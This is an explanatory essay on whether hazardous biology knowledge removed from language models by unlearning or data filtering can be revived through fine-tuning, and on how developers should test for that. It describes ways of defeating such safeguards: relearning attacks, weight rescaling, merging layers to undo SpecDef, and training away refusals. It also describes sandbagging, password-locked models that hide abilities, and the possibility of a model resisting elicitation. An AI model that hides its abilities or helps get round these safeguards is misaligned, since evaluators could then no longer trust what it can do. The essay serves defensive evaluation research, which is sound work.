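MUDMAN is based on the hypothesis, similar to the wrapper account, that ordinary unlearning switches off the machinery behind an ability and then can't change it further, because training only changes weights that contribute to the current output. MUDMAN therefore copies the model and trains the copy to be good at the unwanted task, which switches the machinery back on. It then calculates which weight changes would damage the copy's ability and applies them to the original model, skipping any that would push a weight in the opposite direction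 from the one that ordinary performance requires.

Sondej and colleagues found that MUDMAN was 40% better than TAR at preventing recovery, by their measure. They had adapted TAR to their set-up and left out its opening step, so this isn't quite a comparison with the published method. Their models were also very small, with 14 million to 1 billion weights. In the biology experiment, the model scored only 43.5% on WMDP without any unlearning, so it had little hazardous knowledge to remove.

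The attack they tested is a bigger concern. Sondej and colleagues used only ordinary fine-tuning and did not try prompting attacks or Deeb and Roger's held-out facts test, both of which they recommend for later work. They also tuned the unlearning over hundreds of trials against a fixed retraining stage, whereas a real attacker could tune the attack against the finished model. TAR's results at different learning rates show how much tuning the attack can matter.

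Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from an analysis of which internal changes retraining reverses. A model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and it varies much more in some directions than in others. A few dominant directions reflect features that many texts share, and a large number of minor ones reflect details of particular texts. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly shifts activity along the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that shift. Changes along the minor directions are more persistent. For a direction with variance σ², they derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses after T steps:

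share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here c is a positive constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses about 95% of the change along it. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and retraining reverses about 3%. The formula alone implies that an attacker would need 100 times as many steps to reverse the minor change equally well. Xiao and colleagues argue that the attacker may never manage it, because details peculiar to one text don't help reconstruct those of another. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear, which is reasonable for small changes to the weights and less so for large ones.

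Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the calculation so that unlearning has to work through the minor ones. The best results came from combining it with CIR, a technique by two of MUDMAN's authors that filters the weight updates on a similar principle. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combination lowered a WMDP biology score from 64.0% to 22.8%, and a Deeb-Roger attack raised it only to 26.4%. The model's general exam score barely changed, from 65.1% to 64.5%. This is the most impressive result so far, because the model still works and the held-out knowledge appears not to have returned.

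CIR probably contributed most of the resistance to the attack. On biology, the score after the attack was 29.7% with CIR but not MCU, and 57.5% with MCU but not CIR. Adding MCU to CIR improved the result by 3.3 points, which is about one question, because the held-out test used only a fifth of the 144 biology questions, or about 29. On cybersecurity, MCU made a larger difference, lowering the score after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%, but combining CIR with an older technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, gave 28.5%.

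Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack designed with their method in mind. An attacker who has the original model trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's internal activity. The biology score rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%. They did not test prompting attacks or quantisation. Quantisation stores the weights with less precision, which can accidentally revive unlearned knowledge. The learning-rate comparisons by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also do not include MUDMAN or MCU. TAR, too, had looked strong before other teams attacked it.

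Rosati, Zeng and colleagues propose a defence, SpecDef, which leaves the knowledge in place and makes fine-tuning unstable. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers in a few layers and adds extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay almost the same. When they applied a strong version to an ELM-treated model, every fine-tuning run ruined the model before its biology score could recover. They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by adding more layers, and that the resources this takes grow in proportion to the size of the model. Because SpecDef removes nothing, its success against ordinary fine-tuning is direct evidence that an ability can fail to return and still be in the weights.

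### Small models, exam questions and deliberate unlearning

Among the models of clear size in these unlearning comparisons, the largest had 9 billion weights, while Reflection AI's Beam has about 501 billion. In larger models, more hidden knowledge might remain for a short fine-tuning run to recover, or unlearning methods might be better able to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest. The experiments don't show which is true, and percentages from an 8-billion-weight model are a poor basis for predicting exactly how much training would restore a much larger model's removed abilities.

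Nearly all the scores also come from multiple-choice questions, and a model can recover its exam score without recovering the ability to help someone. RMU makes a model write gibberish when it detects hazardous content. Some of the text strings that Łucki and colleagues found restored most of the exam score, but the model still couldn't hold a conversation. Other strings restored conversation, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. The knowledge was clearly in the weights, yet an attacker would have got little practical help in either case. Fine-tuning may well restore more practical ability, but a multiple-choice score can't confirm that.

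The most serious gap for Heron is that all of these experiments began with deliberate unlearning, not with a hazardous ability that had faded by accident. Training on programming isn't designed to change the biology score, so it might damage the biology knowledge more haphazardly, and some of that damage could be harder to reverse.

Heron's developer could still use Deeb and Roger's method, since it has the earlier checkpoint and can identify independent facts that Heron used to know. If retraining on some of them brought back the others, knowledge would clearly have remained in the weights. If the others did not come back, the result would be harder to interpret than in the original experiments, where a single procedure had suppressed all the facts, so undoing it for some could undo it for the rest. A summer of training on programming may have disrupted each fact differently. The score on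 the held-out facts could then stay low even if the developer could restore every one of them by training briefly on each.

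## Is an ability that was never learned safer than one trained away?

Heron's developer would have less to worry about if Heron had never learned the hazardous biology. Developers can try to keep a model from learning such material by filtering the pretraining data, which means removing unwanted text before training begins. Harmless fine-tuning then has no hazardous knowledge to revive, and an attacker has to collect the missing material and teach it to the model. But a developer who discovers after pretraining that the filter missed something must either repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of the work, or fall back on unlearning.

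### Leaving out the biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and varied only which documents the models saw. The last 50 billion tokens were used in a final stage called annealing, which gives extra weight to instructional and specialist text.

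The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of about 6,000, which are common in hazardous biology papers and rare elsewhere. About nine in ten documents are not flagged and are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, classifies each flagged document as harmful or harmless. Running both stages on all the data would have added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

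Despite its name, the strong filter uses only the blocklist. It removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter also used only the blocklist in pretraining, but it used both stages in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so they wrote two harder versions of the test. One drops the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other, a cloze test, shows the model one answer at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to it, so the model can't compare the options. The table gives the scores before any attack.

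| Model | Harder multiple choice | Cloze test | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, after the usual correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 24% and the filtered models 12% to 14%, so roughly half of the apparent knowledge remained. Some of that is probably test-taking skill that the harder version of the test failed to exclude. The ability that filtering prevented was also fairly modest, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the ordinary WMDP test.

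They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP. Each run went through the papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two processors. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still finished below the unfiltered model's starting score.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training safeguard, which Che and colleagues' benchmark included as representation rerouting, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. A small amount of the same fine-tuning restored that model's old score. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed such safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

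I find a quieter result more persuasive, though the phrase "factor of ten" gets the attention.

The team also fine-tuned the models in the same way on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This resembles the experiment in which Łucki and colleagues revived Zephyr's knowledge with ten harmless samples. If the filtered models had contained hidden biology knowledge, some of it should have come back.

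### Looking it up

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering protected against a wider range of attacks than either did alone. But no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

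They point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is a fair reply when one paper contains the answer, but it is weaker when a novice needs someone to explain twenty papers and work out which ones matter.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, rather than only withholding real biology from them. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they learned how to guess from text that merely sounded like biology.

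It is debatable how much protection 10,000 steps provides. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for little extra money. They put more hope in the cost of data, since Li and colleagues had spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests. EleutherAI, which led the project, claims only "resistance", not "robustness", in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the work. It doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, and it invited others to stress-test the models.

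### Same answers, different speed

Two such tests have followed. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used the strong-filter model from *Deep Ignorance* in their learning-rate comparison. At the higher rate, it passed 60% on WMDP biology after about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had used a rate between the two. The experiments also measured the ability differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but 10,000 steps is no longer a reliable figure for how much training the model needs to recover the ability.

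Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised the more fundamental challenge in October 2026. It relies on many different sets of weights producing exactly the same answers. In the attention component, a model calculates how much each earlier word matters by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. For example, a query weight of 2 times a key weight of 3 gives 6. Multiplying the query weight by 8 and dividing the key weight by 8 changes them to 16 and 0.375, but their product is still 6.

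Training, however, now proceeds differently. In plain gradient descent, the step for each of these weights is proportional to the other weight. The key weight is now an eighth of its former size and its step is eight times as large, so each step moves it 64 times as far relative to its size. The query weight moves 1/64 as far relative to its own size. An attacker can make this change in one pass over the weights, without any data. It takes experiments to find which rescaling will speed up learning, because the arithmetic doesn't show it.

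Rosati, Carbo and colleagues fine-tuned the strong-filter and unfiltered models directly on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and held out the other 100. Each run lasted 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the speed column, which gives medians.

| Model | Rescaling factor | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
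|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (none) | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 (none) | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for rescaling.

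The experiment doesn't establish that much. The researchers sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but never ran the unfiltered model at a factor of 8. By their reasoning, the fair comparison is between each model at its fastest, and an unfiltered model at a factor of 8 might have pulled ahead again. The runs were also about thirty times shorter than the original attack and used plain gradient descent. The effect of rescaling under other training algorithms needs separate analysis.

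The held-out scores matter more than the training scores because a model can memorise the questions it trains on. A gap of six points remained on the held-out questions, but that is only six questions out of 100, too few to tell whether the gap is real. It is also unclear what the filtered model had learned. A model that learned only to choose the longest answer would score about 46%, almost exactly what the filtered model scored without rescaling.

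The challenge refutes one reading of *Deep Ignorance*, that slow recovery under one attack measures how much knowledge is missing. A change that leaves all of a model's answers unchanged can slow recovery just as much. The Wikipedia result still holds, because it concerns whether any of the ability returns without hazardous data, which the October experiments didn't test. An attacker also still needs suitable data, though 1,173 exam questions is much less than 305 million tokens of papers.

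### When the missing ability is easy to learn

Another experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that an ability that was never learned is always safer than one trained away. They taught a tiny language model to sort news stories into four categories, then used unlearning to remove its ability to recognise two of them. The model needed about 252 training steps to regain that ability. A copy that had general pretraining but had never been trained to sort news needed only about 75 steps to learn it, while a model with random weights still hadn't learned it after 1,000.

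The comparison is imperfect because the untaught copy was also much worse at the other two categories. Still, general pretraining had evidently supplied most of what the task required, so never teaching the task gave very little protection. In the one run where the team tried rescaling the scrubbed model, it recovered the ability in 25 steps instead of 280.

Glarou and Jaggi found something similar with medical knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus, measured in tokens, and trained models of up to about a billion weights on the rest. The largest filtered model needed further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the full corpus. Predicting a paper depends partly on its style, which is easier to learn than its content, so this result probably understates how much text it would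 take to teach the knowledge itself, but filtering alone still gave little protection.

Their own method, DETER, adds suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, the training software takes one step that raises the model's error on some of the removed medical documents. This discourages the model from learning medicine throughout pretraining, instead of letting it learn medicine first and then suppressing that knowledge. The table shows how much medical text each billion-weight model needed to catch up.

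| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million |

The advantage over plain filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest, with almost no loss of general performance. Biology performance fell somewhat more than under filtering alone. The result is encouraging for larger models, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model did as well on medical questions as the model trained on token-filtered data.

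### Building in resistance afterwards

Developers who already have a trained model can try other ways to slow recovery. Weight-space regularisation pushes the model's weights away from their old values during unlearning, so that fine-tuning has to move them further to restore the ability. This may damage everything else those weights do. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that distance offers much protection, because a pretrained model already lies close to weights that suit most new tasks. Earlier methods that used gradient ascent to increase the distance were ineffective.

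Distillation discards the old weights and trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the answers of the unlearned one. If the old model retains hazardous biology knowledge but never reveals it in its answers, the new model can't copy it. However, distillation requires training a second model, which unlearning was supposed to avoid, and any knowledge that does appear in the old model's answers can pass to the new one. O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues that reached conclusions similar to theirs, but with models of at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps.

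SpecDef, the defence from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues that makes fine-tuning unstable, works by raising the curvature, or how sharply the error changes as the weights move. In the simplest case, with learning rate η and curvature L, each step does this:

new distance from the best weights = (1 − ηL) × old distance

With curvature L = 1 and learning rate η = 0.1, the distance to the minimum shrinks by a tenth at each step and halves in about seven steps. If L rises to 10,000, the same learning rate multiplies the distance by −999 at each step, and training diverges. An attacker can restore stability by lowering η to 0.0001. But in any direction where the curvature is still 1, halving the distance then takes about 6,900 steps, and rounding may erase such small changes.

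SpecDef raises the curvature by splitting a layer's weights into independent directions, multiplying the strength of the strongest 25 by a large factor, and inserting a new layer that cancels the change. The team usually did this to five layers. Treating ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds. In their tests on a smaller model, exam scores changed by no more than a point.

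The team acknowledge that an attacker could simply merge each altered layer with the layer that cancels it. An attacker could also get around the defence by adding layers, which splits one enormous factor into several moderate ones. A factor of a billion, split over four layers, becomes about 178 in each. With the added layers, an attacked model scored above 60% on WMDP biology within 30 steps. When the team had treated every layer of a small model, undoing the defence made the model four to ten times larger, depending on the factor.

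SpecDef also obstructs legitimate fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to publish weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for protecting against accidental loss of safeguards, not for stopping determined attackers.

### What gets through the filter

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems safer than training an ability away, but only to the extent that the filter worked. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has 98% recall and 44% precision. If a corpus contained 100,000 hazardous documents, a filter with those rates would miss 2,000 of them and remove about 125,000 harmless ones. Feng and colleagues' music experiments suggest that the missed documents could matter, because early exposure mixed into pretraining made an ability more durable.

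Filtering whole documents can be too coarse, even if every document is judged perfectly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents evidence that models learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. A document filter has to either discard a useful textbook because of one hazardous paragraph or let the paragraph through. Filtering individual tokens is more precise, though it still depends on recognising what is hazardous.

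*Beyond Data Filtering* instead favours directing what the model learns from hazardous text into a reserved group of weights, which the developer later deletes. What the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text tends to end up in the same weights, so labelling mistakes do less harm.

A model can still behave unsafely when a filter finds nothing left to remove from its training data. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on pictures that a safety filter had passed as entirely safe still produced unsafe images, at a rate of 23.1% when the pictures came from the real web. Fine-tuning then increased unsafe output, even though four separate classifiers had judged the fine-tuning collection entirely safe.

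O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why biology looks different. Filtering may work for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, such as a laboratory finding, but fail for general tendencies, such as toxic language, that a model can assemble from ordinary material. If so, the argument that a model was never taught something is good for particular facts but poor for skills like planning or troubleshooting, which the model can also learn from harmless science.

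The evidence therefore favours a developer who can show what the filter removed, how much it missed and that harmless fine-tuning does not restore the ability, preferably by comparison with a matched model trained on the unfiltered data. Few developers have published such evidence. Reflection AI filtered Beam's pretraining data for sexual content and personal information, among other things, but left tailored detection of individual harms to future models. Heron's developer is in an even worse position, because Heron once scored 64% on the biology test and a better filter could help only the next model.

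## What must a test that tries to bring the ability back include?

A better filter can't help Heron, so its developer has to find out what the current weights can still do. A serious attempt to bring the ability back might show this, but running the biology test again won't. A developer who wants credit for a decline should therefore have to make that attempt as an attacker would.

Other engineers already work this way. Che and colleagues point out that buildings have to bear several times their expected load. They add that Meta's reported safety testing of its open model families Llama 2 and Llama 3 involved no tampering before release.

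### Writing the test down

The developer first needs a threat model, which describes who might try to restore the ability and with what resources. For Heron, it might describe two competent engineers with a month, $100,000 of computing power and every published biology paper, but no unpublished laboratory records. An amateur working for one afternoon would fail to restore the ability in many models, so a failed attempt means little unless the developer specifies who tried and with what resources.

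Real attackers may also put in far more effort than the testers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, suggests giving testers extra advantages to make up for this, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Heron's testers could have the earlier checkpoint and the records of the summer's training, which an outsider would not have.

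Testers should use several different kinds of methods to try to bring the ability back. They can begin with simple ones, such as rewording the questions, showing Heron worked examples, giving it a search tool or writing the first words of its answer for it. They can then interfere with its internal activity and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning on harmless biology tests whether any remaining ability can be revived, and fine-tuning on hazardous papers tests how far an attacker could get. In the benchmark by Che and colleagues, three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, and the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers differed from all the others. So a tenth way of rewording the questions will probably add little, but a test without fine-tuning is seriously incomplete.

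Each kind of attempt also needs many runs. TAR resisted fine-tuning at one learning rate but failed at another. To avoid relying on one choice of settings, *TamperBench* searches through 40 for every pairing of a model with an attack. Results can also depend on the random seed, a number that fixes details of a training run such as the order of the examples. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes a re-examination of RepNoise and TAR in which repeating the attack with other seeds, or changing the training software or the prompt template, was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

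Suppose an attack would restore Heron's ability on one seed in five. A single run would miss it 80% of the time, and five runs with different seeds would all miss it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). It takes 14 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

A large search can also overstate how much of the ability came back. Nine kinds of attack with 40 settings each would give 360 scores, and the highest would be partly due to luck. If no run restored anything and Heron's true score stayed at 27%, the highest of the 360 scores would still be about 31% on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. Testers can avoid this by picking the best run on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

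The test should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives an example from gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI published in 2025. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused. After fine-tuning that included training it to stop refusing, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

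Fine-tuning can also wreck a model. *TamperBench* counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its general exam score, because a broken model may agree to every request and still be useless to an attacker. That rule suits measuring misuse risk, but a run that restores Heron's biology and ruins its prose is still evidence that the knowledge survived. Testers should therefore keep the results of runs that fall below the threshold as well as those that meet it.

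To interpret the scores, the test must include a comparison model that never had the ability. Suppose the same fine-tuning raises Heron's score from 27% to 58% and the comparison model's from 26% to 44%. The comparison model's 18-point gain must come from new learning or from practice with the exam format. Heron gained 31 points, and the additional gain of about 13 points suggests that its weights had kept some of the knowledge.

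Heron's earlier checkpoint gives testers a target. In most tests for dangerous abilities, testers can't tell how much they missed because they don't know how much there is to find. Here they know that the model once scored 64%. If their best run reaches 40%, they have restored 13 of the 37 lost points, and the other 24 are either gone or could be recovered by a better attempt. The restored ability could also exceed the target, because a summer of training on programming problems may have improved Heron's reasoning, which could make the restored knowledge more useful to an attacker than it was originally.

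Before the first run, the developer should write down when testing will end. It might end as soon as two seeds of the same attack exceed 60%, which would refute the claim that the ability is out of reach, or once the testers have finished every planned run. Without such a rule, it is tempting to stop as soon as the results look reassuring.

Finally, someone other than the developer should review the test, and preferably repeat part of it. *TamperBench* cites a review of tamper-resistance research in which inventors often reported that their defences survived thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. The inventors may have reported their results honestly, since people who build a safeguard tend to think of the attacks they designed it to resist. Shah and colleagues recommend separating testers from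 builders for this reason, either within the company or by bringing in outsiders.

### Trying the test on abilities hidden on purpose

If the testers fail to restore Heron's ability, they need some evidence that their methods could have succeeded. They can get it by trying the same methods on a model that certainly has an ability it doesn't show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training them to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one when it didn't.

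Someone who doesn't know the password sees only the weak answers, but the researchers can type the password to confirm the ability is there. They then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning on good answers to similar problems. The table shows their results on models with about 7 billion weights.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Good answers needed to recover most of the ability | Did it return to roughly the password level? |
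|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one | Yes |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one | Yes |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | A few | No |
| MMLU exam questions | 15,439 | A few hundred | Yes |

A single worked answer can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have uncovered an ability that was already there. Restoring performance on exam questions took far more examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. WMDP also uses one-letter answers, so testers who gave up after fine-tuning Heron on a dozen WMDP questions might well have stopped too early.

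Fine-tuning didn't always restore the ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on answers from a weaker model that was often wrong, performance generally stayed well below the level the locked model reached with the password, however many answers they added. They noted that this weakened Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which had relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to mark answers but no demonstrations, often worked for coding. It did badly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer for the training to reward.

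Heron's developer can avoid much of this difficulty by generating demonstrations with the earlier checkpoint and having the testers throw out the wrong ones. It would still need human experts for problems that the earlier checkpoint could not solve.

How easily an ability comes back also depends on how it was hidden. In a toy task with networks of 18 million weights, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked throughout their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by late fine-tuning. That is still a small amount of data, but the difference suggests that easy success against a late lock may exaggerate how well an unlocking method works in general.

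*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a larger, blind version of the exercise. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during tests. Those two were password-locked versions of a model with 70 billion weights, trained to imitate one with 8 billion. The other three did not sandbag. A second team had to say which were which.

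Using prompts, transcripts and readings of internal activity, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It said it was confident that only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was one of the two locked models. When allowed to fine-tune, the team identified Cedar as locked but still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the relevant task fully restored the ability in both locked models.

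Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models, so without a comparison model, a higher score afterward is weak evidence of a hidden ability.

Taylor and colleagues found that neither training the locked models on other tasks nor training them to stop refusing restored the hidden ability. This seems to conflict with the finding that Zephyr recovered hazardous knowledge after training on ten samples of ordinary text. Perhaps almost any further training can undo what RMU does, whereas the locked models had learned a specific rule about when to perform badly. Testers won't know in advance which kind of hiding they face, so they should try training on both harmless text and demonstrations of the task.

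The game's rules required honest models to stay within five points of their original scores, because Taylor and colleagues could not reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability. Fine-tuning had accidentally lowered two honest models' scores on a hacking test by about ten points, and the organisers dropped that test for both. Although they had trained the models themselves, they couldn't rule out that the ability was merely hidden. Heron's developer can't rule that out either for Heron's 37-point drop.

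Password-locked models are still a useful minimum standard. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses one ordinary locked model and another hardened with circuit breaking, which the researchers assume makes the ability harder to recover. They mention that writing the start of the model's answer partly restores the hidden ability without any training.

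Heron's developer could similarly lock the earlier checkpoint so that it scores 27% without a password, then give the testers three unlabeled models: the locked copy, the current Heron, and a model that never learned the biology. If the testers can't restore the locked copy to around 64%, their failure with Heron is very weak evidence that the ability is gone. If they can, their methods work on at least one kind of hidden ability. An accidental decline may be harder to reverse than a deliberate lock, and Taylor and colleagues warn more generally that real cases may be harder than theirs. A capable model might also resist training meant to reveal its abilities.

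### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model with 117 billion parameters. Before the release, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which it called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model. It was not testing a reported decline, since nobody had claimed that gpt-oss used to be more dangerous.

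The threat model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumed attackers with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They could not build a comparable model from scratch, but they could train the open-weight model much further.

OpenAI played the attacker, using its own reinforcement learning software. It began by rewarding the model for answering requests it would normally refuse, which brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general ability. For biology, the model then practised on specialist questions while using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into a deliberately flawed system. The team blocked websites containing the solutions and kept the hardest puzzles for the final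 test.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, a closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with three leading open models of the time, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
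|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting procedures that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
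| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Break-ins to simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Fine-tuning helped considerably in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it learned to use the browser. Fine-tuning did little in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss hadn't been refusing. Most of the model's failures there were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on a good idea. The team tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, including letting the model pick the best of several next steps, and none added more than four points.

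OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also judged that releasing it would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

The second judgement rests on an uneven comparison, because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The other open models would presumably also have improved with such training. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which doesn't undermine the finding that the release added little. But the table doesn't show how dangerous the other models could become.

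A more serious gap is that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and did not put it back. The team suggests that further pretraining on the removed documents might have raised the scores more than reinforcement learning did, since many harmful abilities depend on knowledge as well as reasoning. OpenAI had only indirect evidence that such pretraining might not have helped much. It had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, and the two did about equally well on biology. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing data.

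Much of OpenAI's procedure would carry over to Heron, especially the explicit threat model and the separate training against refusals. But a developer who says that an ability has gone also needs an earlier, stronger checkpoint to aim for and a twin for separating revived knowledge from new learning. OpenAI had neither, and it didn't need them because an attacker doesn't care where the ability comes from.

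### METR's review

Before finalising the method, OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on it: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI, they made 22 recommendations in total, and it acted on 11.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table lists eight as adopted and one more, from the urgent group, as partly addressed. Among the changes, OpenAI corrected the test on errors in laboratory procedures, which had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again. It also gave gpt-oss more practice at finding such errors, which strengthened the attack where the model was weakest.

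METR pointed out that this was the only one of OpenAI's four established biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. The decision about whether a model was highly dangerous might therefore have depended on this test alone.

METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for calling a model's abilities High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the tests, but not how close either model came to the threshold or whether OpenAI changed the threshold after seeing the results.

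METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each new model. Since new tests keep appearing, it suggests as a compromise that developers update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. Heron's developer could easily do this by sending a reviewer a page stating the target score, the attack budget and the stopping rule before the first run.

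The review was limited in both independence and scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and it removed one reference to a confidential draft. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR read the draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, but its account doesn't mention METR doing any fine-tuning itself. The review was therefore a good check on whether the plan was sensible, but a much weaker check on whether a different team would have got more capability out of the model.

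One excluded scenario is especially relevant to open models. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on. No one involved needs to intend harm, and the start-up could have more resources than the attacker OpenAI had in mind.

### Cost, danger and the missing finish line

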